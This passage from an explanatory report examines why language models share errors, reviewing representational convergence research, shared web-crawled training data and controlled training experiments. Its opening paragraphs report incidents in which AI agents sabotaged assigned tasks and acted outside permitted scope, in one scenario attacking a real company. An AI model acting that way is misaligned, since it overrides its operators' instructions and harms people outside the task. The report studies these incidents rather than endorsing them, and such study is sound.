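Reward for finishing tasks also fails to explain the sabotage that Lynch and colleagues observed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro worked against the task it had received. Every developer's models interfered in that scenario at least occasionally, so they probably share some tendency other than persistence, such as a readiness to act on ethical objections. The experiment does not show where in training this tendency came from.

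Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one model the same task before and after reinforcement learning, and by repeating the task with clear limits and a properly closed environment. None of the case reports includes both comparisons.

### What case reports can establish

The incidents show that agents from several developers can act outside their permitted scope without being told to. They can't be used to compare how often this happens at each developer, because the number of known cases depends on who searched and who published. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. Google knew about its cases in July and confirmed them in September after a newspaper asked, according to the report that Willison quotes. A developer with no disclosed incidents may have safer agents or may not have searched for incidents.

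The incidents were also rare. Anthropic's first search found six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular estimates fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Neither figure is broken down by model in a way that allows comparison between developers. Irregular ran the same scenario on several developers' models, so its records could show how often each model attempted the task and how often it attacked the real company. Those counts would show whether the models differ, but similar rates could still result from either training or the scenario.

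## Inside the networks: whether representations converge as models grow

Incidents and benchmark records show how models behave, but most of the candidate causes predict the same behavior. One of them also predicts that, if networks approach a common solution as they grow, two large networks should internally encode the same inputs in similar ways, even when their developers shared no data or training methods. Researchers can test this on open models by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing the numbers each computes.

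### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, photographs and texts are shadows of the events they record.

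Two networks can represent the same information with different numbers, so the hypothesis concerns which inputs a network treats as similar. For each pair of inputs, the researchers multiply the network's two representations entry by entry and add up the products. The table of results for all pairs is the network's kernel. Two networks have similar representations if their kernels are similar.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer solutions work for all of them. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can encode pictures in many ways, but most of those ways fail once it must also recognize faces, weather and handwriting. The argument assumes that networks train on many tasks and that the remaining solutions resemble each other, though even a small set could contain very different ones. The researchers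 accept that specialized systems, such as those that predict protein structures, might not converge with others.

Larger networks may also converge because they can find the best representation more easily. A small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may learn different approximations of it. This explanation assumes that there is a single best representation, that there is enough data to find it, and that different training objectives favor roughly the same one. If several representations are equally good, size alone does not determine which one a network learns.

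The third reason is that training favors simple solutions, partly through techniques that keep the weights small. This makes a large network less likely to fit its data in a complicated way that no other network shares. Huh and colleagues argue that the preference for simplicity grows stronger as networks get larger. It can make two different architectures converge only if the same solutions are simple for both.

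Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed this third argument in a very simple case, a two-layer network that only multiplies and adds. They proved that such networks can solve a task perfectly and still have almost any kernel. In one solution, the internal encodings of a set of items trace the outline of an elephant. But if the weights must also be as small as possible, the training data determine the kernel completely, so all such solutions share the same kernel. Simulations of more realistic small networks gave similar results, although nobody has proved the same for large language models.

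### The proposed end point

Huh and colleagues also describe what the networks might be converging to. They imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to tell whether the two occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. This is called contrastive learning. The best possible judgement depends on how much more often two observations a and b occur together than they would if they were unrelated. The logarithm of that ratio is their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

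PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose a and b each appear in 1% of time windows and appear together in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01%, so the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence is 50 and the PMI is ln 50, or about 3.9. Unrelated observations have a PMI of 0.

A contrastive network that reaches the optimum has a kernel equal to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between inputs, plus a constant. Since every event has one picture and one description, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two matching descriptions. A network trained only on pictures and a network trained only on text should then have the same kernel.

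The proof requires that one-to-one match between events and observations, which real data do not provide. Captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys the paper's example sentence, "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also requires unlimited data and frequencies even enough for a kernel to reproduce the PMI values. It covers contrastive learning, whereas language models learn mainly by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues point to related results for predictive training and present the PMI kernel as one candidate among several.

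"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested the idea that models' representations converge, using colors as an example. It arranged colors in space according to how often pairs of them occur close together in a collection of small photographs, compared with how often they would by chance (their pointwise mutual information, or PMI). Language models' representations of 20 color words gave roughly the same arrangement, and both resembled the way people perceive colors. Color is a favorable case, though, because pictures and text both describe it directly.

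### Three ways to compare networks

Most tests of the hypothesis use mutual nearest neighbors. For each input, the researchers list the k inputs that each network treats as most similar to it, then calculate

score = average over inputs of (neighbors on both lists) / k

Suppose two networks each list the 10 nearest neighbors of every image in a set of 1,000. If the two lists for an image have 4 neighbors in common, that image scores 0.4. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/999, or 0.01. The measure ignores the neighbors' distances and order.

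Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables instead. The researchers first center each kernel, which removes its row and column averages. If K and L are the centered tables, then

CKA = Σ (Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ) / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j. This is the cosine similarity described earlier, applied to two tables instead of two embeddings. For example, suppose that two networks encode each word as a single number. One gives oak 1, pine 1 and hammer −2, and the other gives oak 1, pine 0 and hammer −1. The products of these numbers fill the two tables, and CKA is 9 / √(36 × 4) = 0.75. A score of 1 means that the kernels are identical apart from scale.

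CKA is a global measure because it includes pairs of unrelated inputs. Huh and colleagues preferred nearest neighbors for this reason, saying that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small connecting layer, and train only that layer. If the combined network still performs well, the two representations are compatible where the networks join. Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with a network trained on pictures of objects and one trained on pictures of places, and the combined network still performed well. The result depends on how simple the connecting layer is, since a complex one could translate between quite different representations.

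### The original experiments

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each of 78 vision models solved, then measured the models' nearest-neighbor similarity on 1,000 photographs of places. The models that solved more tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker models were. But the models also differed in their training data. Sixty were convolutional networks, an older design, trained on a wide range of natural and synthetic image collections. Training on an unusual collection could make a network both less capable and less like the others, so the trend does not show that capability itself makes networks more similar.

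The second experiment compared vision models with language models. The vision models processed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and the language models, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, processed the captions. The researchers compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. Language models that matched a vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

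The highest scores reached only about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared, on average, 1.6 of their 10 neighbors, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Some of it comes from the captions, because longer and more detailed ones gave higher scores.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

Larger networks can score higher on these measures without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. One is width, the number of entries in each representation. If two networks produce random noise with d entries for each of n inputs, their CKA is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for a width of 100 and 0.80 for a width of 4,000. The other is depth. Comparing every layer of a 32-layer network with every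 layer of a 24-layer network gives 768 scores, and the highest is likely to be high by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They assign the captions to the wrong pictures, repeat the whole calculation, including the choice of the best pair of layers, and do this many times. The threshold is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The calibrated score is then

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

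or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw CKA of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.20.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original comparison. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores did not rise consistently with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the narrower Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall arrangement. They say it refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Huh and colleagues' main results used nearest neighbors, so those results survive the correction.

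*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences between the measures. The nearest-neighbor measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, the researchers added a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they connected all 1,024 inputs with the shortest possible set of links, which forms a tree, and counted how many links two networks had in common. After the same correction for size, this overlap generally rose with model size, as the neighbor score did.

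The new measure is less global than it seems, because its tree always links every input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree's links. This probably helps explain why the two scores rank the 204 pairs in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.97.

You et al. then also required the distances to match. A link counted fully only if it had the same relative length in both networks, and a parameter τ controlled how quickly its weight fell as the lengths diverged. The table shows how much of each score remained.

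| τ | Weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10% | Neighbor score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row looks dramatic because its setting is so strict that a link loses most of its weight when its lengths in the two networks differ by only 2%. The scores for loose matching show that many shared links have fairly similar lengths in both networks. More importantly, the scores rose less with model size as the matching became stricter. Larger vision and language models increasingly agree on which inputs are related, but there is much less evidence that they increasingly agree on how closely related those inputs are.

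### Language models compared with each other

Most customers compare one language model with another, and two language models resemble each other more than a language model resembles a vision model. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared 23 base models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction in which a small change to each model's internal state most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then compared how each pair of models arranges these directions, using a version of CKA that corrects for width.

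Language models have a great deal in common internally, but their similarity rose with size only up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. The average similarity score for models from different families was 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Much of this similarity is already present in the final step that turns internal states into words, which scored 0.64 alone.

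The researchers also transferred directions between models. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering one model with rotated directions from another worked 92% as well as steering with directions converted by the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. In another test, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and added it to the image processing of a small Qwen model. The Qwen model then described a picture of a dog as an elephant. This goes further than comparing neighbors because the transferred direction changed what the second model did.

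*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a program that learns to translate one model's text embeddings into another's without seeing any text encoded by both. For one pair of models, the translated embedding was closest to the correct text among 8,192 candidates 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct text ranked near the middle, as it would by chance. The program can succeed only if the two sets of embeddings have a similar overall shape. However, both models do the same job on the same kind of text, which may explain some of the similarity. The program can also bend the space, so distances between embeddings need not match across the two models.

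Other comparisons of language models seem to contradict each other on whether the similarity is local or global. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares transformers with state-space models, such as Mamba, and finds local similarity with global differences, as Gröger and colleagues did. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds the reverse, with broad similarity and much less agreement within small neighborhoods. But the second paper compares relative distances within a neighborhood, not which inputs belong to it. Two models could have the same neighbors and rank them differently.

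Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with learning. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, by CKA, untrained networks with random weights look more alike in their middle layers than trained ones do, but by mutual nearest neighbors, trained networks are three to six times as similar as untrained ones. Untrained networks probably look alike because even a random network gives similar encodings to texts that contain the same words. Shuffling the inputs does not correct for this, because it gives a baseline that assumes no relationship at all. The *Scale, Drivers, and Limits* study also found substantial agreement on lists of invented words, which cannot come from a shared understanding of their meaning. But an untrained model's word directions should be random, so Murphy and Brostow's scores are less open to this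 objection.

Differences in architecture can also keep networks from converging. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how a scene changes after an action. The prediction networks shared a design, but each received images through a different, fixed vision model. Those with transformer-based vision models mostly grew more similar to a reference network during training, and some could be stitched together with little loss. The one with a convolutional vision model stayed different. It also succeeded in only 26% of attempts at a pushing task, compared with 90% for the reference network, so its poor performance may explain the difference just as well as its architecture does.

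### Whether similarity points to a single reality

Even strong evidence that networks are alike would not show that they are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases this objection on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a certain internal state occurs whenever a network processes a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it processes a horse in poor light. We cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog or horse in poor light" and is always correct. Finding the same state in a second network does not help, because that state could be ambiguous in the same way.

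Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with a state to settle what it means. Murphy and Brostow's steering tests begin to do this, although they measure an effect on words and not whether the words are true. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are aligned but objects that their supposed end point, a probability distribution over events, is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the shared end point would be.

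Landau and Keren offer a more modest reading, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. Their reading doesn't depend on any claim about the nature of reality, and it fits the experiments better. A shared model of the data would include mistakes that are common in the data, so networks could become more alike and still repeat the same false claims. If they converged on reality itself, growth should remove those mistakes. Huh and colleagues allow for shared errors. They expect larger models to invent fewer facts if the training data are good and varied enough, and to reflect the data's biases accurately instead of exaggerating them.

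### From similar representations to similar errors

Two networks with similar representations can make the same mistake. If both represent a trick question as similar to a familiar one, both may give the familiar question's answer. But identical representations don't guarantee identical behavior, because the rest of each network can use them differently. For example, two networks could encode loan applicants' income and debt identically, but one could approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt while the other approves anyone whose debt is below a fixed amount. They would approve different people and make different mistakes.

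Braun and colleagues proved that, in their simple networks, the same representation can lead to different outputs and different representations can lead to the same outputs. Models can therefore share errors without sharing representations. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same observation about models whose answers grow more alike over time.

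*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that as the similarity of two networks' representations approaches its maximum, the probability that the networks have nearly equal accuracy approaches 1. Networks with low similarity often had nearly equal accuracy too. Equal accuracy does not imply shared errors, and the similarity between real networks is usually far from its maximum.

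*From Associations to Activations* (2026) shows that representation and behavior can be only loosely connected within a single model. The overlap between the words a model treats as neighbors internally and the words it connects in association tasks was 0.18 to 0.29 at best, depending on the task. The overlap between one model's internal neighbors and the consensus of other models was 0.51 to 0.56, so a model's internal arrangement of words resembled other models' arrangements more than its own associations.

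*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Usama and Chang recorded the internal states and answers of 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each pair of models, they sorted the problems by outcome and calculated CKA for each group.

| Outcome for the two models | Average CKA |
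|---|---|
| Both right | 0.897 |
| One right and one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |

The models' representations were most alike on problems that both got wrong, but they were also more alike when the two answers differed than when they matched. The first result might suggest that internal similarity leads to shared errors, but the second is the opposite of what we would expect if it did.

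These figures are hard to interpret because the groups of problems differ in size, and CKA rises when there are fewer inputs. By the rough formula above, two random-noise representations of width 4,000 would score about 0.95 on 200 problems. Real representations vary in fewer directions than noise, so their baseline is lower, but it may still differ from group to group. Usama and Chang's own comparison shows the problem, since the average CKA was higher between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612).

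One of their results holds up better. They grouped the problems by how many of 14 models solved them, and the hardest and easiest groups were similar in size. CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones, and a nearest-neighbor measure was 0.645 and 0.584. The researchers suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, which makes their internal states more uniform. Mathematics was an exception, with more similarity on the easy problems. The differences are small, and two models can have similar internal states without giving the same wrong answer.

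Usama and Chang also compared layers before and after the point where a simple classifier could first predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models encoded the problems similarly and then processed them differently. The fall is unlikely to be an artifact of size, because the number of problems and the width of the networks do not change between layers.

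Murphy and Brostow found more similarity in later layers, but they compared the directions that stand for words, while Usama and Chang compared the states that problems produce. The findings seem to conflict, but two models could use almost the same internal direction for "elephant" and still differ in which questions lead to it.

A direct test would compare pairs of models instead of groups of problems. Researchers would measure how similar each pair's representations are, then check whether more similar pairs more often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They would have to exclude pairs with a common ancestor and compare pairs of similar accuracy, because both relatedness and accuracy are correlated with shared errors. No published study appears to have done this for language models. The test would also be limited to open models, which is one reason Goel and colleagues compare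 models' answers instead.

Until someone runs that test, there is little evidence that growth alone explains why more accurate models share more errors. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison, similarity stopped rising at about a billion parameters, and most models on the large leaderboards are probably bigger than that. A common internal structure may still make shared errors possible, but something else would have to explain why they keep increasing.

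## Training experiments: the part played by shared pretraining data

If growth alone does not explain why models share errors, the text they train on might. Two models trained on the same web pages could learn the same facts, misconceptions and stock examples. Fortier and colleagues argue that models probably learn to give similar open-ended answers during pretraining, and that later training only reveals or strengthens the tendency. To find out whether shared text is responsible, we need to know how much training text different models have in common, and what changes when researchers train models on different text.

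### How much text the corpora have in common

Most of the large public corpora come from one archive, Common Crawl. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) covers seven of the most popular, including C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and all seven are filtered versions of that archive. Their developers filtered it much as the Olmo team did: they applied simple rules, such as dropping very short texts, removed duplicates and used a trained quality classifier.

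Developers also copy each other's filters. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that the DCLM team trained models on four existing corpora, found that RefinedWeb gave the best results and adopted its simple rules. The Olmo team later followed DCLM. Rules written for RefinedWeb in 2023 may therefore have affected which pages went into Olmo 3's training data in 2025.

Companies with closed models have also used Common Crawl. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists versions of GPT, PaLM, Llama, Jamba and Phi whose developers reported in their own papers that the models trained on parts of it. GPT, PaLM and Llama also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books.

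Corpora built from the same web archive do not necessarily contain the same pages. *FinGPT* (2023) compares its own Finnish corpus, CC-Fi, with the Finnish part of mC4, an older corpus also drawn from Common Crawl. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compares large, mostly English corpora. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applies two quality classifiers to the same Common Crawl snapshot, one of the archive's periodic crawls of the web. *RefinedGAW* (2026) compares a corpus of German academic websites with general German corpora.

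| Comparison | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish mC4 and CC-Fi | 65% of mC4's page addresses are in CC-Fi, and 29% of CC-Fi's are in mC4. | *FinGPT* |
| RedPajama and C4 | Half of RedPajama's distinct documents come from C4. | *What's In My Big Data?* |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier and one based on DCLM's | Of the 1,000 websites that each favors most, 368 are the same. | *Nemotron-CC* |
| German academic corpus and general German corpora | Roughly one document in ten has a match. | *RefinedGAW* |

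The two Finnish percentages differ because CC-Fi is more than twice as large. About a quarter of all web addresses in the two corpora appear in both. When both teams kept a page, their versions of its text were similar but not identical. 73% of the five-word sequences in mC4's version also appeared in CC-Fi's.

Small formatting differences can hide overlap from researchers who look for identical texts. C4 documents make up only 0.04% of the English part of mC4, although the two corpora draw on some of the same crawls. *What's In My Big Data?* tentatively attributes the low overlap to formatting. Comparing pages can also understate how much content two corpora share, because different pages can repeat the same news story or myth.

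*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports the overlap between datasets in tokens rather than as a percentage. The Turkish parts of FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which two teams independently filtered from Common Crawl, share 9.19 billion tokens. In Arabic, C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion, but ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion. The researchers treat agreement between teams as a sign of quality and build new corpora from text that more than one team kept. Developers who adopt this method would make their training data more alike.

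### What closed developers disclose

Overlap figures exist only for corpora that researchers can inspect. For closed models, the best official record is the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Providers have had to publish summaries for new models since August 2025 and have until August 2027 to do so for older ones.

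The summaries give little detail about quantities. Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a provider picks one of three size ranges for its text, the largest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters, both fall in that range. The provider also indicates whether it used public datasets, licensed data, other private data, its own web crawls, user data and synthetic data (text generated by a model). It does not have to give proportions, and nobody outside the company audits the answers.

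The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes what was missing in August 2026, when the EU could begin enforcing the rule. Most providers named Common Crawl but not which snapshots they used. No provider had listed the websites it crawled itself, although the template asks for them. Some also left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them.

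The AI Accountability Lab grades public summaries of models' training content for transparency and usefulness, using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has grown to 80 summaries. Apertus, the open Swiss model, received A for transparency and A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+. The lab also believes that 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, should have a summary but lack one, though it calls this analysis preliminary.

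A customer can therefore learn that two providers both used Common Crawl, but not whether they kept the same pages or how much of each corpus came from sources that a rival could not easily obtain. OpenAI and Meta, for example, both report training on data from their own users. Such data could make their models differ from others, but only if it makes up a substantial share of the training text.

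### An early result from image classifiers

Closed developers' training data is unknown, so researchers have to train models themselves to measure the effect of data. Some of the clearest early evidence came from image recognition. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image classifiers with ResNet-50, a standard network. Their main comparison included only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy could not explain differences in errors.

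The researchers measured the share of images that exactly one model of a pair classified correctly. This is the opposite of error consistency, since a higher share means that the models fail on different images. The share was lowest when the two models differed only in their random starting weights. It rose as the training methods differed more, from changes in the training settings to changes in the architecture, then the training objective, and finally the dataset.

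ResNet-50, trained on labeled photographs, classified 76.5% of the images correctly, and ALIGN, trained to match web images with the text around them, classified 75.5% correctly. Combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%. CLIP, another model trained on images and text, did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on nature.

The ranking does not isolate the effect of data, because the models whose errors differed most usually had both a different dataset and a different training objective. ALIGN is one example. Only two of the 82 models had a different objective but the same data. Training objectives vary less among language models, since almost all of them learn to predict the next token.

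### The same data with a different random seed

To measure the effect of different data, researchers first need to know how much models differ when trained on the same data. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten times each. All runs used the Pile, a corpus of about 300 billion tokens. Runs of the same size also shared the same architecture and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training text.

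The runs developed in very similar ways. Models of each size began to give better-than-random answers after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and reached similar accuracy at the end. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were exceptions, with sudden jumps in their prediction error during training. A preference for male words over female ones appeared at about the same stage in all sizes, although the bias tests gave variable results. Models could learn such a preference from a shared corpus whatever their starting weights.

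Models with similar accuracy still often gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance as error consistency does but compares the options that models choose. On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and each model chooses every option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two models trained on exactly the same text would give the same answer on about 63% of the questions.

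Commercial models may not disagree this much. Models this small often have low confidence in their answers, so a slight difference in training can change them. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) suggests that reruns may become more alike as models get larger. It uses the same 50 runs to compare how much attention (the weight a transformer gives to each token when processing the others) different parts of a text receive. Agreement between one run and the average of the other nine rose from 0.78 at the smallest size to 0.95 and 0.94 at the two largest. However, models with similar attention patterns may still give different answers.

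In the same comparison across 67 different models, one model's agreement with the average of the other 66 was 0.87, not far below the 0.94 to 0.95 for the larger reruns. But some of this similarity does not depend on what a text means. Among models with the same tokenizer as the reruns, agreement was 0.83 on real text and still 0.60 on random tokens.

Models trained on different data can still develop in similar ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tracked models with different architectures, sizes and corpora during training. It compared the probability each model gave to a word with predictions based on how often sequences of up to five words occur. The models passed through similar phases, which suggests that learning to predict text imposes some common order of development. This could contribute to similar behavior,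 but the study doesn't show whether the finished models make the same mistakes.

### Different recipes made from similar text

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of controlled data experiments. The researchers trained models on 25 data recipes, which are different selections or mixtures of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. This makes 1,050 models, though only the largest size has three complete runs per recipe, because they stopped the extra runs of smaller models early.

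Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small experiments can identify the best training data. In about 80% of comparisons between two data recipes, the recipe that worked better for models with 150 million parameters also did so for models with 1 billion. For some recipes, the standard deviation of the largest model's accuracy across random seeds reached 2 percentage points on most tests. An apparent difference between two corpora can therefore be partly due to chance, and one run on each is not enough to determine whether it is.

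These comparisons concern accuracy, not shared errors, but the design can also separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied DataDecide models given identical safety training. They found that failure patterns correlated at 0.98 for copies of one pretraining run, 0.81 across runs on the same data and 0.78 across data recipes.

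A new run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.17, and a different recipe lowered it by only another 0.03. In the 2021 results, by contrast, models trained on different data had the least similar errors. The findings may differ because the 2021 study changed the data much more. Labeled photographs and captioned web images are different kinds of training material, whereas the 25 recipes draw on similar web text. C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline all come from Common Crawl, several recipes only remove one ingredient such as code or Reddit posts, and three blend the same two corpora in different proportions.

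The remaining correlation of 0.78 is also hard to attribute. The models had the same later training, which could have made them fail in similar ways even if pretraining had left them different. Some failures could also be common to almost any model, just as some benchmark questions are hard for all of them. The models are also small, and changing the recipe might have a different effect in large commercial ones. The result therefore shows only that switching among these recipes added little to the difference already made by changing the run, not that pretraining data matter little.

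Li and colleagues took a more direct approach and varied the share of training examples that two models had in common from none to all. For text, they split a small corpus, either Shakespeare or a collection of simple stories, into 80 blocks and trained pairs of small language models on blocks that overlapped by varying amounts. Similarity between the models' representations, measured with CKA, generally rose with overlap, both on text like the training data and on Wikipedia text that neither model had seen. They found the same pattern in image classifiers, with a few exceptions in a third type of network.

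The training goal mattered as well. In another experiment, researchers trained two image classifiers on the same pictures but varied what the labels described. One model might learn to name the shape in a picture while the other learned to name the digit. The more the labels had in common, the more similar the models' representations became. Most language models share the goal of predicting the next token, so they would probably still be somewhat similar even if their developers shared no text.

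These results support shared data as a cause of similar representations, but not yet of shared errors. The models were tiny, the two models in each pair had the same architecture, and the comparison didn't cover wrong answers. Even at zero overlap, the two models trained on different parts of the same collection. Two halves of Shakespeare, for example, still share an author, vocabulary and subjects.

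### Why nobody has tested truly separate data

Researchers could test the effect of shared pretraining data by building two corpora with no common sources and as little repeated content as possible. They would train several models on each corpus, all with the same architecture and settings, and compare the models' wrong answers before any post-training. Comparing pairs trained on the same corpus with pairs trained on different corpora would show how much of the similarity comes from shared data and how much remains without it.

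Suppose two models trained on the same corpus choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions both miss, compared with 50% for models trained on separate corpora and 33% for random choice. Shared data would then account for 10 of the 27 points above chance. The other 17 would come from other causes, such as tempting wrong options, the architecture or the task of predicting text. If the rate for separate corpora were 35%, shared data would account for almost all of the agreement above chance. No published experiment on language models appears to report these rates.

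Training commercial-scale models on completely independent data may be impossible. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes such independence as unattainable because models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Olmo all draw on the same large web sources. Partly for this reason, the paper compares language models with vision models, since text and pictures overlap very little as data. But it acknowledges that it still can't fully separate the influence of shared data from that of the world the data describe. Even texts written independently, such as two encyclopedias, will agree on most facts and may repeat some of the same popular mistakes.

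A smaller test is more realistic. Each DataDecide model trained on at most 100 billion tokens, and researchers could probably assemble two separate corpora of that size. The German academic corpus shows that a carefully chosen collection can have little overlap with general web data. Models trained on the two corpora would also need similar accuracy, because a large gap changes how often they can fail together.

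Models trained only on openly licensed text come closer to such a test. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for reuse, including patents, court decisions, old books, research papers and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They used it to train two models with seven billion parameters, called Comma. They excluded text generated by language models, which removes one way a model could pick up another model's habits.

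However, the Common Pile overlaps with the web corpora. It includes openly licensed pages from 52 Common Crawl snapshots, as well as Wikipedia, code from GitHub and scientific papers, all of which are common in other training corpora. The team also filtered the web pages with DCLM's quality classifier, but set the threshold so low that it removed only the noisiest text. A model trained on the Common Pile and one trained on FineWeb would share some training text, though far less than a model trained on FineWeb and one trained on DCLM-Baseline.

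Kandpal and colleagues also tested how such data change a model's strengths by training otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on their corpus, the Common Pile, did best on MMLU and ARC, which mostly test academic knowledge, while the FineWeb model did better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile has too few blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies. The seven-billion-parameter Comma model showed a similar pattern compared with web-trained models of the same size, including the first Llama.

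Models with different strengths should fail on somewhat different questions, so this is indirect evidence that data affect which errors models share. It doesn't show whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail. The most informative pair in the controlled comparison may be the FineWeb model and one trained on KL3M, a corpus made up almost entirely of government documents. The two have the same architecture and training settings but learned from very different text. Kandpal and colleagues compared their accuracy. Comparing their wrong answers would come closer to the missing experiment than any of the studies above.

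## Comparing checkpoints: what post-training adds

Pretraining text is only one possible cause of similarity between models. The assistants that customers use have also been post-trained, and researchers disagree about what post-training contributes. Some think it creates the sameness in chatbots' answers, and others think it exposes preferences the base model already had. Researchers investigate this by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved after each training stage. Several open developers publish them, so anyone can put the same questions to one model before and after each stage.

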